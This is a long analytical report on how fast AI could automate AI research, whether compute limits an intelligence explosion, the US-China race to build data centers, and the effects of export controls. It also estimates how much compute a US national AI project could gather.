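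If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027 and a working year, about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028. If it doubles every 196 days, it will reach those lengths in early 2028 and at the end of 2029. This range includes OpenAI's target, but a system that completes half of a set of well-defined tasks may still be unable to run a research program.

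Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI already does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't check how it judged individual tasks.

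Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two results are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

Staff report much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which the figure was about four times. They think the Anthropic figure is probably too high. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. People are poor judges of how much AI increases their productivity, and a 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

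A test in July 2026 came closer to real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors might have judged the agents' work strictly because it competed with their own.

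OpenAI's own claims support this. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

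AI is therefore much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether a result is right. Its judgment shows signs of improving too. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, the 2025 models only matched the staff, but Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Whether research is automated in 2028 or much later may depend mostly on how fast this judgment improves, and METR's horizons don't measure judgment directly.

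### How much experiments limit automated researchers

Even excellent automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula for research output:

(aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r sets how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is below one, each input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. If it is above one, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

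If a = 0.5 and the units are chosen so that K, L and output all start at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes r equal to −1 and output equal to 2KL/(K + L). With K held at 1, output approaches 2 as L grows, so adding researchers can never do more than double it. With an elasticity of one, output is the square root of K times L, and a million times more researchers raise it a thousandfold.

Aschenbrenner's forecast lies between these two cases. A tenfold gain from a million times more researchers implies an elasticity of about 0.77, so he already assumes that experiments would hold the researchers back. He considers a tenfold gain conservative because automated researchers would choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies told him they could use 3 to 10 times less compute on most projects just by avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative tests. He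 also expects that a late-2020s cluster could train 100,000 models as large as GPT-4 in a year, which would allow many small-scale tests.

Aschenbrenner says the best objection he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people at AI companies make most of the progress on leading models. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumored to have much more compute for experiments than OpenAI but wasn't far ahead. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute, since the groups also differ in talent, secrecy and goals.

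*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI companies' past choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, one can probably replace the other fairly easily. The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024.

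The answer depends on how they count compute. When they use the raw amount, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a million times more researchers would raise output about 320,000-fold in the example above. When they instead count how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

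Both estimates are shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed, based only on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

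The estimates would be affected if the ratio changed, but not by a constant error in it. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The first depends on how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. At that elasticity, compute would eventually limit output, although in the example output could still rise about 325-fold first.

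The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers this question central to the debate. If a small experiment reliably predicts the result of a large one, automated researchers can make rapid progress with the chips they have. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the past efficiency gain may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Such innovations could be hard to find, or nearly useless, without very large runs.

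A real limit could still allow a big burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, finds that with r = −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), unlimited AI researchers would raise the pace about 30-fold, three times the speedup Aschenbrenner expects. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think everyone in this debate is relying on weak data. An AI company could settle much of the debate by randomly varying how much labor and compute its teams get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

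### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A burst of progress ends quickly if each discovery makes the next one much harder. Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favors continued acceleration. By his estimate, algorithmic efficiency improved about 100-fold in four years while research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, so each doubling of staff came with two doublings of efficiency. But this credits the staff with all the progress, and on his trend compute also grew about 100-fold in four years. If compute counts for half of research effort, each doubling of effort brought only about 1.3 doublings of efficiency.

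Cunningham and colleagues make a more careful calculation and count compute among the inputs. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if companies added no more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This happens if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first term at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

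They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and probably made engineers little or no faster. If Anthropic's staff really are four times as productive now, their productivity rose by an average of 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Total research output rises by less than staff productivity because staff are only one input to research.

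But the average could hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points, then reached four times its starting level over the next eight. The recent gain would be about 16 percent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. They take the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but also list an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold. With tenfold gains and the same growth in inputs, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below even the 9 percent average. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this extra effort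 doesn't bring much faster progress, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

Tadepalli, writing in late October 2026, instead argues that AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Without the efficiency gains, a fixed number of chips would be spread over more and more tasks, and research would still be slowed by the tasks that need people if AI only became more efficient. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating. The share of tasks AI can do is growing much faster than necessary.

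In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, since he chose the range of inputs to cover the published evidence. In another 37 percent of cases, the share of tasks grows fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined.

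Two features of the model probably make self-sustaining acceleration look too likely. It includes the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments. It also measures a task's difficulty by its length, so an AI in the model can do any task shorter than its METR horizon. The agents in the July test could do all the engineering but still reached conclusions the authors rejected, a kind of failure that task length doesn't measure.

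AI could also improve very quickly at a narrow set of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect automated research to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Some of these gains have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The race argument depends on AI also getting better at designing weapons, planning operations and running factories, which might not happen even if its scores on programming tests keep rising.

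### What a bottleneck does to the value of chips

If experiments do limit automated researchers, a short lead is less dangerous and a government has less reason to panic, but chips become more valuable. The table starts with a million times more researchers and the original amount of compute, then adds chips.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with a million times more researchers | about 2 | 1,000 | about 320,000 |
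| Effect of doubling compute for experiments | doubles output | raises output 41 percent | almost none |
| Effect of doubling compute for both experiments and AI researchers | doubles output | doubles output | doubles output |

The values in the last row are all the same because, once AI does all the research, the researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many of both. It would probably not progress ten times as fast, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

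The elasticity affects whether a country with fewer chips can catch up by improving its algorithms. If it is high, more efficient algorithms let that country run many more automated researchers on the same chips, which can make up for its smaller supply. If it is low, better algorithms help only if they also let experiments use less compute. Aschenbrenner thinks they would. But if companies use every gain in efficiency to train a more capable flagship model, and experiments have to grow in scale with it, the number of experiments they can run stays the same. A lead in chips would then last until the other country built more chips.

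The bottleneck therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying but strengthens his case for continuing to build. In a fast explosion, a country depends on the chips already running when it begins, and a data center that opens two years later may be too late. If progress is slower and limited by experiments, new chips remain useful for years, so a government that wants to stay ahead would have more reason to keep building. If both governments reasoned this way, rivalry could add more to the buildout than it would in a short race.

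Companies would want those chips even without a foreign rival. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which in turn improves the AI. They consider this loop already visible in individual companies. If automated researchers make each chip more productive, OpenAI and Anthropic have the same reason to outbuild each other as the US has to outbuild China. Early automation would then enlarge the commercial buildout too.

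## Whether China is racing to build at this scale

If Beijing expected AI to automate research within a few years, it would want every chip it could get. China is building data centers very quickly, but it lacks the advanced chips to fill them, and it discourages its companies from buying the American chips that Washington is willing to sell.

### How far apart the two countries are

China is fairly close to the United States in data-center capacity but much further behind in AI compute and spending. The capacity figures below come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in the Financial Times by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu. The other figures come from Rhodium Group's August 2026 report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which cites Epoch AI for the shares of world compute.

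| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| Share of world AI compute, April 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI companies' data-center spending, 2022 and 2023 | – | – | 5 to 1 |
| AI companies' data-center spending, 2025 | – | – | 10 to 1 |

The capacity figures don't show how much is used for AI because they include data centers that host websites and bank records. Companies in China have another 50 GW under construction or announced, but forecasts differ widely on how much of it will run. The head of China's National Energy Administration expects data centers to use 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 in 2025, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. That is an average of 91 GW, roughly what all the operating and announced sites would use at full load. The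 research firm BNEF expects capacity to somewhat more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). If capacity starts at SemiAnalysis's figure, it would reach about 50 GW.

Chinese chips also deliver less computing for the same power. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same computing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW of IT power and probably runs on Huawei chips. The campus has less than half as much compute per gigawatt as Abilene, and about a twelfth as much total compute as Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

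The largest Chinese spending plan is also small by American standards. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, officials are drafting a five-year program of data centers. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. Reuters puts the total at 2 trillion yuan. Spread evenly, the plan comes to about $59 billion a year, which is less than Amazon spent in the third quarter and 8 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026.

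The plan excludes private companies. Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in April that Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. If all Chinese companies spend about a tenth of what the four American ones spent in 2025, they would add roughly $40 billion a year. That would bring the Chinese total to around $100 billion, a seventh of the American figure. Some of the state money may replace spending that would have happened anyway.

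Data centers cost less to build in China. SemiAnalysis visited the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia and put its cost at a fifth that of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. But that estimate probably excludes chips. At Abilene, the building, land and utility works account for $12 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt, so cutting those costs by four-fifths would reduce the total by only about a quarter.

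Chip production limits China more than money does. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million to over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027, depending on how many of the processors work and how much factory capacity goes to AI chips instead of phones. Even if each chip matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, a year's output would fill only 2 to 11 GW at the Bayin campus's ratio of compute to power. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its faster Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

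Finished AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. US rules ban the sale of this memory to China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT aims to begin mass-producing an older generation of it in 2026 but has yet to prove it can. A memory shortage could therefore keep Ascend output well below what the supply of processors would allow.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. Chan puts them several months or more behind. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that the usual assumption of a six-month lag no longer holds in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their example is a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about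 as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. By that measure, the lag in cybersecurity is only slightly shorter than six months.

The committees also find that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect those models' answers and trained their own models on them, a technique called distillation. A developer that can do this can stay close to the leader with much less compute, so it has less reason to match the leader's buildout. But it cannot overtake the leader this way, and it could fall behind quickly if American companies kept their best models for internal research.

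### Signs of a race

Ulanqab, a city of under two million people in Inner Mongolia, is the strongest visible evidence of a Chinese race. By the end of 2025 it had signed 84 data-center projects worth over 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion, according to Toyo Keizai's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景*. Xataka counts 89 projects, including 86 for AI. An industry executive told Olcott and Wu that companies had committed to about 15 GW there. Even the higher estimate of China's 2027 chip output would not fill that capacity.

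The city offers cheap land, a cold climate and electricity at about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. Many of its data centers should take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months for a typical American one. One company is converting a closed high school into a data center. The energy company Envision built the first 120 MW of the Galaxy campus in under a year and plans to reach 800 MW by the end of 2027, close to the size of the Stargate campus in Abilene. As many as 30,000 workers have come to the city, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*.

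Some of the companies building in China openly want AGI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, reaffirmed that goal in a July memo to employees, and Rhodium Group says DeepSeek shares it. DeepSeek plans to add a gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab this year, according to Xataka. If it succeeds, the site will be about as large as the biggest American ones, but with Chinese chips it would provide only about half as much compute as they do.

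The state is helping too. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. The government also wants to connect scattered data centers into one national network by 2028. The plan resembles the pooling of compute that makes China a serious competitor in the AI 2027 scenario. But a network that sends ordinary computing jobs to whichever site has room is much easier to build than one that trains a single model on different chips in distant cities.

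The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI program in 2024. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a broader contest. One chapter covers China's "Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", meaning the whole chain from chip factories to trained models. A country could want that control to reach AGI first, or simply to sell AI products without depending on foreign suppliers.

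*Two Loops*, a March working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, emphasizes commercial competition. Free Chinese models make it cheap to put AI into factories and robots. Those machines generate data that improves the models, which strengthens China's manufacturing. If this is China's advantage, the country could win a large share of the world's AI business without building a cluster as big as Colossus 2.

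### Signs of other aims

Beijing's main AI policy promotes adoption. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" program aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach over 70 percent "penetration" of the economy by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Those targets are too vague to measure, but they give officials a reason to build many data centers even if they don't believe in superintelligence. Rhodium Group expects that spreading AI agents through the economy would require a massive expansion of cloud computing.

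The other priority is self-reliance. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers and called for Chinese hardware and software to go from "usable" to "easy to use", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The draft spending plan reserves at least 80 percent of the technology for local suppliers. Data centers that use Chinese processors instead of Nvidia's already get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water.

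This policy would hurt China badly if AGI is close. Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, but as of June Nvidia had not begun shipping them, which Bloomberg took as a sign that Beijing was increasingly confident in local hardware. A government that thought the next two years would decide the balance of power would probably take the chips and worry about dependence later. If it expected the contest to last decades, it would have more reason to avoid a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. Beijing's behavior fits the longer timetable better, though Beijing could also be holding out for better chips.

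Low use of existing data centers is also evidence against a race. China used only 36.8 percent of its AI computing capacity in 2025, according to state research academy figures cited by Xataka. Much of the demand comes from eastern cities, far from the cheap sites in the west. But Edison Lee, an analyst at Jefferies, told the Financial Times that he saw no risk of overbuilding because demand was accelerating. Chip rental prices have risen, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*. Both accounts could be right if developers are short of good chips while older or badly located centers are underused. In that case, China's usable capacity is smaller than the official total.

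Local officials also have an economic reason to build, since youth unemployment is high and large construction sites bring jobs. The policy of moving computing to the energy-rich west dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, according to Mint's *China's AI power play*. So part of today's construction continues a regional development program that would exist without an AI race.

China has companies that want AGI and a government that mainly wants AI adoption and independence. The United States is fairly similar, since its companies also pursue AGI and its government pays for little of the compute. If Washington looks only at what Chinese developers want, it may wrongly conclude that Beijing has started a state AGI project.

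### What export controls do to the two buildouts

China's leading developers have repeatedly said that limited access to compute is a core constraint on their ability to compete with American companies. Without export controls, they would buy more of the scarce Nvidia chips that now go to American companies, so the controls probably make the American buildout somewhat larger in the short run. The controls also make China a weaker competitor, which reduces any pressure on Washington to spend more.

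For several years the controls moved some of China's compute abroad, so part of the buildout in Southeast Asia served Chinese developers. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. As demand fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, all of which became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

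A Commerce Department rule aimed at this practice took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A chip's rating in these units is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its rating is 15,832 and the limit is about 758 H100s.

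Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. The same run would take about 21 times as long on 758 H100s, so the rule's limit is high enough for small projects but too low for training a leading model. The limit covers linked data centers as well as single sites, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting up the work. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The license requirement exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

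The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore keep building in those countries while local competitors wait for approval. If Chinese customers leave, some chips there will become available to others, and China's share of usable compute will fall while the world total stays the same.

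The rule may not last in its present form. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The law firm adds that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to give it power over such sales. A data-center owner could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

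Controls also encourage China to replace what it cannot buy. China's five leading makers of chip-manufacturing tools grew at an average of 36 percent a year in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank by 3 percent a year. Beijing has activated a $47.5 billion state fund for the chip industry. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reaction in software. Around major US policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of open AI projects much more than American developers did. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that use less compute.

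These patterns don't prove that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance, which Jin and colleagues note was already a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. But the controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to go along with that drive, since an inferior Chinese chip is more attractive when the better foreign one might become unavailable. The result could be a smaller Chinese buildout in the 2020s and a larger, more independent one later.

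China can retaliate in ways that would slow American construction. It produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which manufacturers need for the cores of fiber-optic cables. An AI rack can require dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack. China restricted germanium exports in 2023 after earlier US chip controls. An escalating technology dispute could therefore reduce both countries' buildouts, even while politicians in both describe the buildout as a race.

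### How self-improving AI changes the case for controls

In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds put AI that builds better AI at the center of the debate over export controls. Anthropic and many others who favor a hard line on China think the United States has only a short time, perhaps months, to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others who favor selling chips to China see self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development.

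Goujon and Reynolds estimate the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
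|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls more than triple the 2030 gap if Chinese production expands slowly, but add much less if it expands quickly. The table assumes that American policy doesn't affect Chinese production, but opponents of the controls argue that the controls speed it up. If strict controls turned a slow expansion into a quick one, the 2030 gap would be 5 to 1, the same as under the transactional policy with slow expansion, and the United States would have gained only a larger lead in the years before 2030.

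The value of that temporary lead depends on how soon AI research is automated and how sharply progress then speeds up, so people who agree about Huawei's factories can still disagree about export controls.

Controls could also substitute for a faster American buildout. Amodei wants limits on the pace of frontier development, and Rhodium Group describes the argument for combining such limits with controls, which is that the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. A 12-to-1 lead would give American companies more room to pause a dangerous training run. But their closest competitors are other American companies, so they might not slow down without an agreement among themselves.

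Goujon and Reynolds think US policy will most likely be inconsistent and fall between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Beijing would keep building its own supply in the meantime.

### How to tell whether each government is reacting to the other

Rivalry could push the buildout far beyond what customers would pay for if each government enlarged its plans whenever the other did. So far, the US government has reacted to China mainly with restrictions. American companies cite Chinese power plants when they ask for permits, but they already wanted the electricity. The Chinese government's clearest reaction has been its push for domestic chips, which responds more to American controls than to American spending.

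The $295 billion plan builds on the 2021 program and belongs to a wider infrastructure plan that also covers water and electricity, though Bloomberg describes it as part of an effort to surpass the United States. With work on the power grid, the five-year total could reach $735 billion, about what four American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. Officials trying to match the American buildout would have planned to spend more, unless they thought China could not get enough chips to use the money.

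The plan was still a draft in June, so its final size will help show what is driving China's buildout. If Beijing enlarges it soon after the November rule, and demand from Chinese customers hasn't changed much, American controls are probably adding to the buildout. An increase after a jump in American spending, with no new controls, would be better evidence of a race in scale. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that officials set a target by comparing it with American compute.

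Large purchases of H200s, despite Beijing's preference for local suppliers, would also suggest that speed had become more important to it than independence. So would a government order to take chips from many companies and give them to one developer for a single training run. China could put AI into factories and hospitals without taking either step.

In the United States, the equivalent would be public money for compute that companies had no commercial reason to buy, justified by estimates of Chinese capacity. The House committees recommend building an American alternative to Chinese open models, but this would enlarge the buildout only if it paid for extra chips or brought more customers to American data centers. If the gap reached 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict controls and American companies kept raising their budgets at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that fear of China was setting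 those budgets.

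## How much compute a US national project could add

The US government could make a much larger training run possible by pooling the AI chips of American companies, which together own several times as many as any one of them. Pooling would not enlarge the buildout, however. That would take public money on top of what the companies already spend, which is now a larger share of GDP than the United States spent on its space program at the height of Apollo.

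The most detailed estimate of what a national project could do is Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Epoch AI, 2025). They consider a project, started by the US government, that pools private companies' AI resources and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They conclude that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run as of July 2025. They assume ample money and political support to focus on the physical limits, and they don't predict that such a project will happen.

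### Two routes to the estimate

Berg and Ho's first calculation assumes three years of spending at NASA's Apollo-era peak of 0.8 percent of GDP, which is about $244 billion a year in today's economy. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent, or about $122 billion a year. Aschenbrenner gives 0.4 percent for Apollo, probably because he leaves out the rest of NASA.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
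|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | – | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with 30 percent more compute per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Speed per dollar of an H100, in 16-bit operations | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
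| Share of peak speed the chips sustain | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gain from using 8-bit operations | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The project would own about 17 million H100-equivalents. Its training run would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-4's, which Berg and Ho put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They describe the project's run as about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, but that ratio better fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

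The second calculation counts the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. Using Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI compute, Berg and Ho estimate that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and that companies would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on more. The total would come to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say is enough for a 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run in 100 days. That would require the chips to run at 65 percent of their peak speed. At 40 percent, they would perform only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but this is close to the headline estimate, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion much.

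Berg and Ho say the project would be about two years ahead of the trend in training runs. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the rate they use for comparison, it will take about four and a half years to grow 500-fold and will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of fivefold growth would move that date to spring 2029 and cut the project's lead to less than a year and a half. The project's schedule is also tight, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, before the last of that year's chips are running.

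### The power requirement

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. They start with an eight-H100 server that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and add 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 GW. Their estimate is lower because newer chips do the same computing with less power, and Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year.

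They also list the 40 percent utilization rate as an assumption. They don't show the full calculation, but they appear to have multiplied the power by that rate. If so, the average chip has to be about twice as efficient as an H100, which takes about two years of improvement. Otherwise, it would have to be five times as efficient, which would take almost five years of improvement, too much for a stock that includes many chips from 2025 and earlier.

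Multiplying by utilization probably makes the power figure much too low. A chip that achieves 40 percent of its peak arithmetic speed still uses energy to move data and to wait for other chips, and a site needs enough power for peak demand. Without the utilization factor, the requirement rises to 18.5 GW. The hardware in the Abilene expansion provides about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 22 GW of IT power, almost ten times what the largest site under construction should have in 2028.

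Berg and Ho concluded that power would not limit the project more than chips would, partly because companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would be more than enough for a project that needed 7.4 GW, but less than half of what a 22 GW project would need. They also expected the government to use its emergency powers to give the project priority for equipment.

The higher requirement matters mainly if the government wants all the chips in one place, which Berg and Ho treat as the hardest case. Chips that companies have already installed have power at their current sites. The government could instead try to train one model across many sites, but it would have to make different kinds of chips work together, as China's planned national network would, because American companies use Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

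### What pooling adds and what money adds

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling US compute would, on its own, give the largest project four to five times as much compute, an increase equal to about a year of normal growth. AI 2027 projects that the leading company will have 15–20 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States as a whole has about 75 percent, which implies nearly the same gain from pooling.

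Most of the remaining gain comes from using every chip in the country for one training run, rather than from Apollo-scale spending. Berg and Ho expected companies to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware without a national project, and they note that an Apollo-size budget would match this trend.

The table shows these effects separately for the end of 2027, assuming 40 percent utilization and fourfold yearly growth in training compute from the largest run of mid-2025.

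| | H100-equivalents used for 100 days | Size of the run | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's largest run, if the trend continues | about 1.9 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | – |
| Pooled chips, with the usual share used for the largest run | 7.5–9.4 million | 5–6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4–5 times |
| Pooled chips, all used for one run | 27 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 14 times |
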